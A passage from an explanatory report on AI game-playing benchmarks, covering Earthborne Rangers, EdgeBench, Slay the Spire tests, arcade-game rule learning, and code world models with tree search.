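But the second guide may also have contained more information. If the recommended deck is much stronger than the ones the models had been choosing, it could account for most of the extra gain, even for a model that uses general advice well. Testers could check this by giving some models only the deck and others only the steps. The two gains are also hard to compare because Epoch AI changed its scoring in the same update, from averaging the last fifth of the playthroughs to taking the better of the last two.

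### Sound notes and the same mistakes

Without a guide, a model has to write its own advice. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* summarises an audit of the test by Generality Labs, which Epoch AI hired. The auditors found that models did not correct contradictions in their notes and often filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes. They suggested making the models reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure.

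Better notes might not have been enough. Guo and colleagues describe two consecutive games of CircleCat, where the cat escapes if it reaches the edge of the board. The agent, CEL, rewrites a long strategy text as it plays. Before its 50th game, this text already contained the good advice to close gaps that several escape routes share, instead of just blocking the squares next to the cat.

In game 50, the agent recognised that the cat was close when it got within two rows of the top edge, but didn't block an edge square until the cat was one row away, and the cat escaped through another. The agent then lengthened its strategy text by about a tenth. In game 51, the cat again came within one row of the top, next to two open edge squares. The agent blocked one and noted that the other was still open, and the cat escaped through the same square as in game 50.

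Guo and colleagues suggest that the agent needed a rule for a particular situation, such as closing the shared exits at the top as soon as the cat enters the upper part of the board. Epoch AI made a similar change when it added specific steps to its strategy guide. But Guo and colleagues did not test their rule. They also picked these games to illustrate failures, so the games do not show how often such failures happen.

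The agent may also learn the wrong lesson from a loss. Near the end of two games of Othello, another agent, ReasoningBank, correctly stated what it had to work out to keep its options open. Both times it ran out of legal moves and lost, 12–24 and 11–25. Guo and colleagues trace such losses to much earlier moves, but the agent's reflections dealt mainly with the ending.

Their results for people show that players can improve without winning much more often. The human players' moves got better, but between their first ten games and their last ten, the median win rate rose only from 0% to 10% in Four in a Row and stayed at 0% in Othello and 20% in CircleCat. It seems unlikely that the models in Earthborne Rangers were also learning without scoring higher, because they didn't get better at avoiding fatigue either.

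### Long runs with feedback

Two of the same models improved with experience in another test that came out the same month, from researchers at ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of the Chinese company behind TikTok. *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 134 tasks, with at least 12 hours for each. Most of the tasks are in science, software and other professional work, but eight are games, including NetHack, text adventures and a transport business simulation (ByteDance Seed, *EdgeBench* project page, 2026).

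A model can test its work any number of times and submit it to a separate judging program, which returns a score or other feedback. Claude Opus 4.8's best score, averaged over all tasks, rose from 39.0 out of 100 after two hours to 51.3 after twelve, and GPT-5.5's rose from 36.8 to 48.4. In the games, both models finished at about 39.

Zhu and colleagues found that the average scores closely follow a curve,

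*S*(*t*) = *S*max ÷ (1 + (*t*mid ÷ *t*)^*β*),

where *t* is the time spent on the task, *S*max is the score at which the curve levels off, *t*mid is the time needed to reach half of it, and *β* sets how steep the rise is. The curve shows the best score so far, which can never fall and may rise through luck alone if a model makes enough attempts. A good fit is therefore not proof of learning. Several other S-shaped curves also fit almost as well.

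To separate learning from luck, Zhu and colleagues tested Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks in two ways, each allowing 12 hours per task. In one, it worked continuously and kept its files and history. In the other, it made six two-hour attempts, starting from nothing each time, and only the best counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0, and the best of the six attempts averaged 36.1.

This is good evidence that the model built on its earlier work, but that work included saved files as well as what it had learned. A model that has written half a program does not have to write that half again. In Earthborne Rangers, every playthrough starts from the beginning, and only the model's memory and notes carry over. This may explain much of the difference between the two tests.

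Feedback was also much quicker in many of the ByteDance tasks. In one, GPT-5.5 reconstructed a gravitational-wave signal from detector data and submitted 224 versions in 12 hours. Only 27 raised its best score by at least 0.1 points, but those 27 helped raise it from 42.8 to 67.0. A model with ten playthroughs of a long board game can make far fewer failed attempts.

The two groups also disagreed about whether newer models learn faster. Epoch AI saw no sign of this in July. Zhu and colleagues measured how much models improved in two hours on 18 tasks where their first scores were similar. The gain grew about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and across the leading models it doubled roughly every three months.

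### Earthborne Rangers scores since July

Newer models have begun to improve with practice in Earthborne Rangers too. Epoch AI now calculates a learning score,

learning score = best of the last two playthroughs after practice − best of two playthroughs without practice.

The second figure comes from separate runs in which the model has only two playthroughs and knows that both count. At the time of the July audit, the learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, in one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two. Other leading models gained two to three.

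The comparison with people is also better supported than it was. Epoch AI recruited 15 people with varying experience of the game and paid them to play it for up to 60 hours each. Two dropped out early. The others had the same information as the models and a similar text display, and could practise for up to eight playthroughs before the two that counted. The best participant completed all 21 objectives. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, leading models have scored above the median participant on average and have occasionally matched the best one. *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* (Chen, 2026) reported in October that models were also improving quickly at another card game.

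GPT-6 Astra at first did even better. It got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a staff page that summarises the researcher's reports. The card let it avoid much of the usual work of managing fatigue and travelling efficiently. The best human player had used the same trick. Astra differed from earlier models in how well it used the card's text. They could look up the text just as easily and had played the card, but had not discovered how much they could do with it.

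Epoch AI has since banned the card, because it wants to test more than whether a model can find one trick. It acknowledges that finding the trick was still a legitimate way to play well. The perfect scores are weaker evidence of learning from practice, since a model could find the trick by studying the cards beforehand or by experimenting.

The harness also affects the scores. Like Qingze's Pokémon harness, it replaces the older part of a long history with a summary, a step called compaction. In August, Epoch AI compared compacting at 250,000 tokens with waiting until the model was close to its limit. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher with the earlier compaction, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. These differences equal 2.8 and 2.5 objectives, about the same as the effect of the first strategy guide. But they cannot explain the flat curves in July, because those tests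 already compacted at 250,000 tokens, which suited both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

Epoch AI originally used a simple harness, and a few informal trials with the coding tools Claude Code and Codex brought no significant improvement. Practicing for 18 playthroughs instead of ten also helped little. In September, Epoch AI added a version in which a model can direct up to four copies of itself that play at the same time, hoping it will try more strategies.

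### Did the agent learn it from the game?

A model can also give better answers after practice without having learned those answers from playing. *AstronautBench* (Yu and Tian, 2026) tests for this with Outer Wilds, a 2019 game about exploring a small solar system. Every 22 minutes the sun explodes and everything resets except what the player has learned, which they often need to get further. For example, an electrical layer blocks the way to one planet's core, but a player who knows that jellyfish insulate against electricity can ride through inside one.

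The agents played eight of these loops and kept notes linked to recordings of their play. After each loop, they answered 164 questions about the game's world and had to cite the moments in the recordings that supported each answer. Two language models then judged whether each answer was correct and whether the cited moments supported it.

GPT-6.1 Sol's correct answers rose from 24 (14.6% of the questions) after the first loop to 44 (26.8%) after the eighth. One judge accepted the evidence for only 26 of the final 44, and the other for 30. Yu and Tian add a point for each correct answer with good evidence and subtract one for each correct answer without it. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the first judge's final score was therefore (26 − 18) ÷ 164 × 100 = 4.9, down from 7.3 after the first loop. The second judge's score rose from 8.5 to 9.8.

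The model may have learned the unsupported answers from its training data, which probably includes guides to Outer Wilds. The judges may also have been too strict with some answers. They had no reference pictures, so they might reject a recording that showed the right character but not the character's name.

The agent discovered nine of the facts recorded in the game's log by the end of the third loop and none after that, although it went on to reach 13 more places. However, 21 of its answers became correct after the third loop, and 12 of those cited only evidence from earlier loops. The agent was apparently still learning by getting answers out of old recordings and notes, but this did not help it uncover new facts in the log.

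A second GPT-6.1 Sol agent, without the organised notes, reached 47 places and discovered six facts, compared with 57 places and nine facts for the first agent. But Yu and Tian ran each version only once and told only the first agent about the quiz, so the notes may not have caused the difference.

No agent correctly answered any of the ten questions about how to do something, such as getting past the electrical layer. The agents may never have seen the evidence they needed. They had trouble controlling the character and the ship, so they might have chosen the right place to go but failed to get there.

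## Slay the Spire 2 and newly written arcade games

A model is less likely to have read about a newer game than about Outer Wilds, but it may still know the genre well, or an earlier game in the same series. Slay the Spire 2, which came out in March 2026, is a useful case because players have written at length about its predecessor, which is nearly a decade old.

### How the two games work

In both games the player climbs a tower and fights monsters with a deck of cards. Each attempt, called a run, starts with a small, weak deck. After most fights the player may add one of several random cards to it. The player also picks a route through a branching map and collects relics, which have permanent effects, and potions, which work once. A player who dies starts again with a new map, enemies and rewards. *AlphaDefect* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a full run of the sequel covers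 about 50 floors in three acts and, with one of the characters, takes about 800 decisions.

Most of those decisions come in fights. Suppose the player has three energy and holds two Strikes and three Defends, each of which uses one energy. A Strike does 6 damage, a Defend blocks 5, and the enemy is about to attack for 11. If the enemy has 12 health left, two Strikes kill it before it can attack. If it has 13, it survives, and even if the player uses the last energy on a Defend, they lose 11 − 5 = 6 health. Three Defends would have blocked the whole attack. A player who has memorized every card still has to do this arithmetic for each new hand, which is why Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticSTS*, consider recall much less useful in the sequel than calculation.

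Choosing cards for the deck is harder to reduce to arithmetic. Taking many cards helps the player survive the next few fights, but the best cards then come up less often. The final bosses have so much health that the player needs a deck whose damage keeps growing during the fight. Chen and colleagues note that such a deck is often very different from one that does well early.

Both games have difficulty levels called Ascensions, each of which adds a handicap. The original has 20, and its hardest challenge also requires the player to beat an extra final boss, the Heart. The sequel has 10 so far. It keeps the basic course of a run and three of the original characters, the Ironclad, the Silent and the Defect, and adds the Regent and the Necrobinder (hamatti, *Slay the Spire 2*). The sequel is still in early access, which means its developer sells an unfinished version and keeps changing it.

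### SpireClimb

In October 2026, Benjamin Ou and Simon Chen of Epoch AI published SpireClimb, which tests language models on both games. The models play through a general computer-use harness, so they have to click the right things on the screen as well as choose good moves.

Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the original Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at the easiest setting. GPT-6 Astra won 98%. At the hardest setting, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% of its runs, Astra won 17%, and the other models won almost none.

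Models probably knew the basics of the game when they were still playing it badly. In early March 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had Claude Opus 4.6 write text versions of Slay the Spire and another card game. The results were somewhat broken but mostly playable, which would have required a fair knowledge of the cards and rules. The later improvement may have come from better planning, more reliable clicking, or both.

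SpireBench, another test, had 20 models play the original game at Ascension 20. According to Chen and colleagues, the leading models matched the average human player but remained far behind experts. In 2024, *LLMs May Not Be Human-Level Players, But They Can Be Testers*, by Xiao and Yang, used models to measure how hard the game's fights were. Those models still played worse than the average person.

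Hideaki Fujiwara (2026), in the Japanese games magazine Automaton, describes research in which recent models, including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, struggled in the second half of runs at the hardest setting because they played too safely. That would fit the conflict between surviving the next fight and preparing for the last one. In Earthborne Rangers, models made nearly the opposite mistake, going straight for objectives and taking avoidable fatigue. General advice about caution would therefore help in one game and hurt in the other.

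### How much carries over from the first game

Ou and Simon Chen included Slay the Spire 2 to check whether the models' scores depended on what they knew about the original. Astra won 35% of its runs at the sequel's hardest setting. Mantell and Stewart conclude that the scores on the original did not come solely from prior knowledge, since the models know less about the sequel and the best ones still did reasonably well.

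The higher win rate in the sequel is hard to interpret by itself, because the sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's. Top human players win an estimated 95% of runs in the sequel, compared with 85% in the original. Astra's win rates in the two games don't rule out that it could have won 50% of its runs in the sequel if it had known that game as well as it knows the original.

The sequel also closely resembles the original. Bayjinger, who writes a newsletter, found that the sequel's strongest players had often spent about a thousand hours on the original and thought the experience carried over fairly directly. Reviewers disagree about how new the game is. *Slay the Spire 2 feels more like a sequel than a DLC*, by Randall, responds to another PC Gamer writer who found it more like a remake. A model that has read a lot about the first game already knows to keep its deck focused,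 what the returning characters are good at, and how to read an enemy's next move. Astra's wins are therefore good evidence that it can adapt what it knows to new cards and enemies, but weaker evidence that it could learn an unrelated game.

It is also unclear whether the sequel was new to Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Claude Opus 4.6 was in use before the sequel came out, so it cannot have been trained on players' guides to it. But Astra came out in September, six months after the game. By May, the fan site Spire Codex had a public database of the sequel's 576 cards, 293 relics and 115 monsters, which later models could have been trained on. Mantell and Stewart don't say when the models' training data ends, and the release dates alone don't show that the sequel was new to either model.

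The developer of *Slay the Spire 2* keeps adding and changing content, so some of what a model had read would soon have been out of date. Written knowledge of the game also does not guarantee good play. Chen and colleagues report that the agent in *AgenticSTS*, which gives a language model extensive information about the game, won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty.

Testers could learn more by comparing characters. If a model depends on what it knows about the original game, it should do better with the returning characters (the Ironclad, the Silent and the Defect) than with the new ones (the Regent and the Necrobinder). Testers would have to adjust for how strong each character is. On one November version of the game, players won 14.8% of their uploaded runs at the hardest setting with the Defect and 17.1% with the Regent, so for people the new character was if anything slightly easier.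 Testers could also quiz the model on the new cards to see how much it had read about them.

### Programs that learned only by playing

*Amber Eye*, by 8e9f, describes a specialised program that began with almost no knowledge of the original Slay the Spire and practised by playing about 13.8 million games in a month on a desktop computer. It then won 90 of 100 runs with the Ironclad at the hardest setting. The program also searches through possible moves in a simulator that contains the game's rules, so it doesn't have to learn them from experience.

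Chen and colleagues trained a separate network for each of six characters in Slay the Spire 2, including the Fool, who joined the game in November. The Defect's network learned from 6.7 billion decisions, about the number in eight million complete runs. Without searching ahead, the networks won 62–77% of runs at the hardest setting. With a search that had no access to hidden cards or future events, they won 68–80%.

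| Player | Original, hardest setting | Sequel, hardest setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 17% | 35% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | – |
| Runs uploaded by players of all levels | – | 11–20% |
| Amber Eye | 90% (Ironclad only) | – |
| AlphaDefect, with search | – | 68–80% |
| Top human players (estimate) | 85% | 95% |

The figures for Slay the Spire 2 come from several versions of the game, and the language models had to use the screen while the specialised programs received the game's data directly. The uploaded runs come from people who chose to share them. Even so, Astra probably plays the sequel better than most people who try its hardest setting, and much worse than a program trained on millions of games of it.

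The specialised skill was narrow, however. When the Fool's network played the Necrobinder without further training, it won none of 192 runs, although both characters face the same tower. The Defect's network did win about as often as before on a newer version of the game, once Chen and colleagues had added the new content to its lists. Language models have had far less practice, but their general knowledge of card games lets them play any character passably from the start.

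### General Video Game AI

Knowledge of an earlier game can still help a program play the sequel, so researchers also test programs on many small games that they can rewrite. General Video Game AI is a framework of simple two-dimensional arcade games for such tests. A short description in a special language, VGDL, defines each game's objects, what happens when they touch, and how the player wins or loses, so researchers can make a new game by changing a few lines.

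A version of the framework for language models has 118 games. The models played them without practice or worked examples, and often misjudged where things were and what a move would do. More structured prompts helped only partly. Julian Togelius, a New York University professor who works on the framework, said of the models in an interview summarised in NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*: "They fail. They absolutely suck. All of them."

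NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* summarises a paper in which Togelius and colleagues argue that the famous successes of game-playing AI came from systems each tuned to a single game. Reinforcement learning takes millions or billions of plays, and the resulting program may fail if somebody changes the colours on the screen. Programs that plan ahead are more general, but they need a fast and accurate simulation, which most video games do not provide. Language models play unfamiliar games surprisingly badly, and when they do well in a familiar game, they often rely on software written for it.

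Their explanation is that language models learn from text and have seen few sequences of game states and actions. Chess is an exception because there is a vast record of moves. Togelius and colleagues think programming is another exception. Like a player, a programmer has clear goals and gets quick feedback, in this case from tests, and models have trained on a huge amount of code.

They propose that a general game player should learn a new game in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours, without prior exposure to the game or massive simulation. They consider this far beyond current systems.

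### Learning the rules of ten arcade games

Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, measured how quickly people and programs learn games of this kind, using ten games written in VGDL with four levels each. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and has to discover what each colour does. Touching yellow might be fatal, for example, or the player might win by removing every green square.

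They recruited people online and kept the results of 120, who each played five of the games. One group learned from experience alone, while the other two also read advice written by an earlier human player or by a program.

The program that Colas and colleagues built keeps 20 candidate theories of the game's rules. Each theory is a small VGDL program, so it can be run to predict what will happen. The program judges a theory *T* by the formula

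P(*T* | *E*, *L*) ∝ P(*E* | *T*) × P(*L* | *T*) × P(*T*),

where *E* is its experience so far and *L* is any advice it has read. The last term favours theories with fewer rules. The first asks how likely the observed events would be if the theory were true, which the program estimates by simulating each step 20 times. For the middle term, the language model Llama 3.1 70B estimates how likely someone who believed the theory would be to write that advice.

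Suppose two equally probable theories differ only in whether yellow is deadly, and the player receives advice to avoid yellow. Suppose also that Llama assigns that message ten times as high a probability if its author believes yellow is deadly than if its author doesn't. The probability that yellow is deadly then rises from 50% to 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%, before the player touches a yellow square.

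To decide what to do next, the program looks for collisions that might earn points and collisions for which its theories predict different results. It then uses the best theory to plan a short sequence of moves.

With ten lives per game and no advice, the program solved all ten games and the median person solved nine. A standard deep reinforcement learning program completed no levels. Llama 3.1 70B, playing directly with a scratch pad and written reasoning, never completed more than one level of any game, and in seven of the games it often completed none.

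People's results varied widely. In one game, players had to combine objects to make new ones. A quarter of them tested the combinations systematically and did about as well as the program, while another 40% finished fewer than two of the four levels. In a game that required fast planning to protect allies, the median person completed no levels and the program usually completed all four.

Human advice reduced the median number of attempts from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the program. It helped least in games that mainly needed quick reactions. About 11% of the messages contained mistakes, and one player who read a false warning about green squares avoided them for three attempts.

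Llama did not benefit significantly from the advice when it played directly, and it completed the first level in only three of the ten games. But when the same model interpreted advice for the theory-building program, the program learned faster. Llama could evidently get useful information from the messages, but it seems to have been unable to use that knowledge to play well. A version of the program that knew the true rules finished most games in its first life, which suggests that a competent planner can play well once it knows the rules.

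The comparison favours the theory-building program, though. Colas and colleagues gave it the language the games were written in, so the correct rules were always among the theories it could form. It also received object positions as data and could simulate thousands of moves. Reinforcement learning normally needs far more than ten lives, so its failure was expected. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, long before the models that did well in 2026.

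### Games written by a model

Hand-written games eventually become known too. Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of strategy tests that use a fixed set of classic games. They argue in *GENSTRAT* that models may come to master all of the games, and that the results do not show how a model would handle a different situation.

*Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (Verma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced gg-bench, a test that generates new games instead of using a fixed set. A language model invents two-player games, describes them in words and programs them. For each game, a program trained by reinforcement learning, through play against itself, serves as the opponent. The model under test receives the description, the current position and a list of legal moves.

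GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 7–9% of their games. o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which were trained to reason at length, won 31–36% on average. All of the models read the same rules and none could have studied the games beforehand, so prior knowledge of these games cannot explain the gap. But their opponents had practised each game and the language models had not, so a model could have understood the rules and still won few games. The games may also resemble existing ones, since the model that invented them had learned from descriptions of real games.

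### The results of 2026 and the "tens of hours" standard

Several results from 2026 count against parts of Togelius and colleagues' argument. Claude Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed from screenshots, and the models in SpireClimb used ordinary mouse clicks, so good play no longer requires an elaborate harness made for one game. Claude Opus 5.5 improved with practice at Earthborne Rangers, though Togelius and colleagues say language models lack the means to build up knowledge over a long period of play. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

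None of these results quite meets the standard set by Togelius and colleagues. FireRed has countless guides, and Slay the Spire 2 has a famous predecessor. The ARC-AGI-3 games are unfamiliar, but they are small and turn-based. The fan-made Pokémon game may come closest, as it is long and had no guide. Fable 5 was still in the first mission after almost nine hours, but it is an older model than Astra.

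Hours are also an awkward measure of a language model's experience. A slow model spends much of its time writing out its reasoning, while several copies can play at once and share notes, gaining more experience per hour than any person could. Counting actions or complete playthroughs would be fairer. Testers could give the latest models and skilled people the same amount of play in a large new game with no predecessor, and compare how well each group plays at the end.

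## Turning rules into a program that plays

Colas and colleagues' theory-building program had to discover a game's rules before it could plan with them. Most board and card games come with written rules, so a language model can translate these into code and let a search program choose the moves. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tried this on ten games with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*. A world model is a player's working account of how a game responds to each action, and a code world model is one written as a program.

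### From rules to code

The model receives the game's written rules and the records of five complete games between players who moved at random. It then writes Python functions that list the legal moves, work out the position after a move, and report whose turn it is, what each player can see and who has won. Its program for noughts and crosses, for example, lists the eight winning lines and checks whether one player holds all three squares in any of them.

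The software then turns the recorded moves into tests. If a record shows X taking the centre of an empty board, the program has to produce a board with X in the centre and O to move. If it produces something else or crashes, the model gets the error message and repairs the code. The software keeps several versions of the program, and for the next repair it tends to pick one that passes many tests or has had few repairs. It stops when a version passes every test or after 500 calls to the model.

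Noughts and crosses and Connect Four needed two calls on average, a new chess variant about five, and backgammon about 17. In the five games without hidden information, the finished programs were at least 99.9% accurate on 10,000 moves from other games.

### Monte Carlo tree search

These programs contain the rules but no advice on which legal move is best. Monte Carlo tree search estimates this by simulating many games from the current position. Each simulation first follows moves that have done well or that the search has rarely tried. When the simulation reaches a position the search has not recorded, the search adds the position, finishes the game with random moves, and credits the result to every move that led to it. To choose which move to simulate next, the search can use the UCB rule from the bandit task, with moves in place of buttons. *SYMPHONY* (2026) gives a general version in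 which a constant sets the size of the bonus for rarely tried moves. The example below uses the same constant as the bandit task.

Suppose a player has three legal moves and the search has simulated 20 games, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0:

| Move | Simulated games | Wins | Average result | Bonus | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 8 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 1.47 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
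| C | 3 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The search tries B next, although A has won more often. If that game is a loss, B's value drops to 1.36 and the search tries A next.

The search keeps the same counts for the opponent's replies and picks the ones that are good for the opponent. This corrects errors caused by the random moves. A may look strong only because a random opponent rarely finds the one reply that defeats it. As the counts build up, the simulated opponent chooses that reply more often. If A wins only 4 of its next 29 games, its average falls from 0.73 to 0.30, and the search spends more time on B. When the simulations run out, the program typically plays the move with the most visits. Lehrach and colleagues used 1,000 simulations for every move.

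None of this requires any knowledge of strategy. Gemini could contribute some by writing a function that estimates how good a position is, to replace the random moves at the end of each simulation. But these functions improved play in only two of the ten games.

### Results against direct play

Lehrach and colleagues invented four of the games so that they could not have been in the model's training data. One is noughts and crosses on a six-by-six board, where four in a row wins. Another is a chess variant on a five-by-five board, with infantry, cavalry and a general that the opponent has to capture. The larger noughts and crosses is close to well-known games, but the chess variant seems to have been unfamiliar. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) asked a model from the GPT-5.4 family about the chess variant's board, pieces and moves, and it answered that it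 did not know. The same model correctly described a simple form of poker.

In the main comparison, the search program played against Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves. Gemini had the same rules and five sample games, but no list of legal moves, and an illegal move lost the game. The table shows the games without hidden information, each played 200 times.

| Game | New | Search program won | Drawn | Gemini won | Wins by Gemini's forfeit |
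|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | no | 5 | 195 | 0 | 0 |
| Connect Four | no | 200 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Backgammon | no | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Larger noughts and crosses | yes | 182 | 1 | 17 | 0 |
| Five-by-five chess | yes | 200 | 0 | 0 | 189 |

The backgammon and chess results provide little evidence about Gemini's strategy, because it nearly always lost by failing to make a valid move. In Connect Four and the larger noughts and crosses, it almost always followed the rules but still lost. Gemini 2.5 Pro is an old model by now, but the newer models Rada and Lisý tested also lost to a search program at Connect Four. Aguilar Martín had the small model GPT-5.4-mini write a Connect Four program, which won 29–1 against the same model choosing moves directly. The whole experiment cost about 13 cents in model calls.

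### Hidden cards

In many card games, the player does not know the full position, so the search has no single position to start from. Suppose a deck has only a jack, a queen and a king, and the player holds the king. The opponent must have the jack or the queen. The search picks one of these at random for each simulation and pools the results, because the player has to choose a move without knowing which card the opponent holds.

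In larger games, listing every possibility takes too long, so Gemini also wrote a function that invents a possible history of the game, including the hidden cards. The software tests this function by replaying the invented history and checking that the player would have seen exactly what they saw in the real game. The records of sample games revealed the hidden cards afterwards in some experiments but never in others, where this check was the main evidence that the program was right.

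The program matched or beat Gemini's direct play in four of the five games of this kind. The exception was Hand of War, a new card game, in which the program lost 118 of 200 matches to Gemini, 50 of them because it forfeited. Its success in gin rummy, a card game with a complicated scoring phase, is weak evidence that it played well. It beat Gemini only because Gemini forfeited almost every match, and it lost slightly on average to an opponent that moved at random. After 500 calls, the program still failed about a quarter of its gin rummy tests on new play.

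In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with three billion weights to write such programs. The training made more of its programs valid, but games with hidden information remained hard for this model too.

### Exact rules and looking ahead

A model that plays directly has to reconstruct the position from text on every turn, and may apply a rule correctly on one move and fail to apply it on the next. A program stores the position exactly and runs the same code each time. It can also track every piece accurately through thousands of possible continuations.

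Some of the same researchers later tested how much the rules help without the search. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write code that only checks whether a move is legal. Illegal moves had caused 78% of its losses in the Game Arena chess competition. The model still chose every move, but had to choose again if a move failed the check. The code prevented all illegal moves in tests of 145 games. In 16 two-player games, Flash with the check won 56% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no check, and lost 38%.

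Lou and colleagues consider a full world model "unnecessarily onerous" for complex games where a fairly simple strategy works. But a legality check would hardly have helped Gemini in Connect Four, where it forfeited only three matches, so the search program's advantage there must come mostly from looking ahead. This can help even when the model has to predict the results of moves itself. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a 2023 method in which a language model predicted what each move would do while a tree search selected which moves to explore. With this method, a model with 33 billion weights outperformed GPT-4 reasoning step by step on block-stacking puzzles.

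### When the program is wrong, slow or blind

A program can pass all its tests and still lack an important rule. Aguilar Martín added a rule to the five-by-five chess game: if nobody has captured a general after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. This rule decided about 2.5% of games between random players, who tend to lose their generals early, but about half of games between search programs. Aguilar Martín then left the rule out of the written instructions and had GPT-5.4-mini write the program 20 times.

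Nine of the programs passed every test, and in all nine cases the rule had not decided any of the sample games. They scored 34.5% against the same search with the true rules, where an equal player would score 50%. When the instructions were complete, all 20 programs passed and scored 47.1%. Aguilar Martín estimates the expected harm from a missing rule as

harm = loss in score without the rule × (1 − *r*)^*N*,

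where *r* is the share of random games that the rule decides and *N* is the number of sample games. With 40 samples, the chance of never seeing this rule is 0.975^40, or about 36%. In a separate test with a handwritten program, leaving out the rule alone cost 9.1 percentage points, so the expected harm is about 3.3 points. With five samples, as in the DeepMind study, the chance of missing such a rule would be 88%, and only the written instructions could supply it.

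The GPT-5 models in these tests translated the rules they had read but did not work out the missing one, even when given more examples, including ones chosen to show it. Stronger models with more freedom to experiment can do better. In *Twin*, Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write simulators for ARC-AGI-3 games, which come without instructions. Before each move, the simulator had to reproduce everything that had happened so far. With this method, the model scored 93.3% on the public games, up from 61.1% with an ordinary coding harness. The goal was harder to find than the rules, because every move tests the rules but only finishing a level confirms the goal.

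Nearly perfect test results do not guarantee strong play either. In backgammon, a search using Gemini's program won only 15 of 200 games against the same search using the true rules. Lehrach and colleagues describe the two as similarly good in every game without hidden information, but their backgammon figures contradict this, and they do not explain the difference.

Search also takes time, since the program has to simulate many games before each move. Lehrach and colleagues tried replacing it with a small neural network, which they trained inside the program for ten million steps against an opponent that moved at random. The trained network could choose a move immediately. In Connect Four, it won 92 of 100 games against Gemini when it moved first, but only 2 of 100 when it moved second, possibly because it had trained against such a weak opponent.

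A game like Super Mario Bros. would be even harder because the program would have to recognise objects on the screen, predict their movement precisely and finish its search before the next jump. Lehrach and colleagues leave games with visual interfaces to future work. *Mind-Studio* (2026) addresses part of the problem by having a model write programs for Atari games and comparing the programs' predictions with the real screen, pixel by pixel.

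### Whose ability is it?

One view is that the ability to play belongs to the search program. In the DeepMind study, the researchers supplied the search, and Gemini chose no moves once its code was running. The same search plays at least as well when a person writes the rules. People who write strong chess programs are usually much weaker players than their programs, and people don't credit them with the programs' wins. The Connect Four network used the same program as the search did but played far worse, so correct rules are not enough to play well.

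The opposing view is that writing the program is itself a use of knowledge, like working through a problem with pencil and paper. *Agentic Large Language Models* connects this view to the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued that a notebook can count as part of a person's thinking if the person reliably consults it. A comparison between two models suggests that the model deserves some of the credit. Aguilar Martín gave GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5-nano the complete rules of five-by-five chess and five attempts each. GPT-5.4-mini wrote four programs that passed the tests and GPT-5-nano wrote none, so the same search could play well with the first model's programs but not with the second's.

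The comparison with pencil and paper seems weakest when researchers supply the search, because a person working on paper still decides what to do. It is stronger when the model also writes the method for choosing moves. Lou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash do this for 16 single-player games. The programs ran without the model and earned an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. Even then, it is more accurate to say that Flash can write a good player than that it plays well. *Agentic Large Language Models* similarly treats a simulator as part of the whole system rather than part of the model.

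The strongest models may no longer need to maintain such a program. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared agents that kept a runnable model of each ARC-AGI-3 game with agents that only had to keep a written description. With GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort, both kinds finished every public level, though the agent with the tested program scored higher. The agents with written descriptions could still run short pieces of code, so the comparison did not test playing without code.

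To compare models fairly, we therefore need to know whether they may run code and who wrote the search. According to *Algebraic World Model* (2026), the Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's common minimal setup, does not let models run code. The paper's system, in which Claude Opus 5 writes rules as code, scored 100 on 23 of the 25 public games. We cannot compare that result directly with Opus 5's score in the Standard harness, where the model has to work out the consequences of each move itself.

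## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2: puzzles kept out of the training data

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are two sets of grid puzzles that come without written rules, unlike the board games that models turn into code. The solver sees a few examples of a hidden rule, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so in theory there is no guide for a model to remember.

### Buying skill

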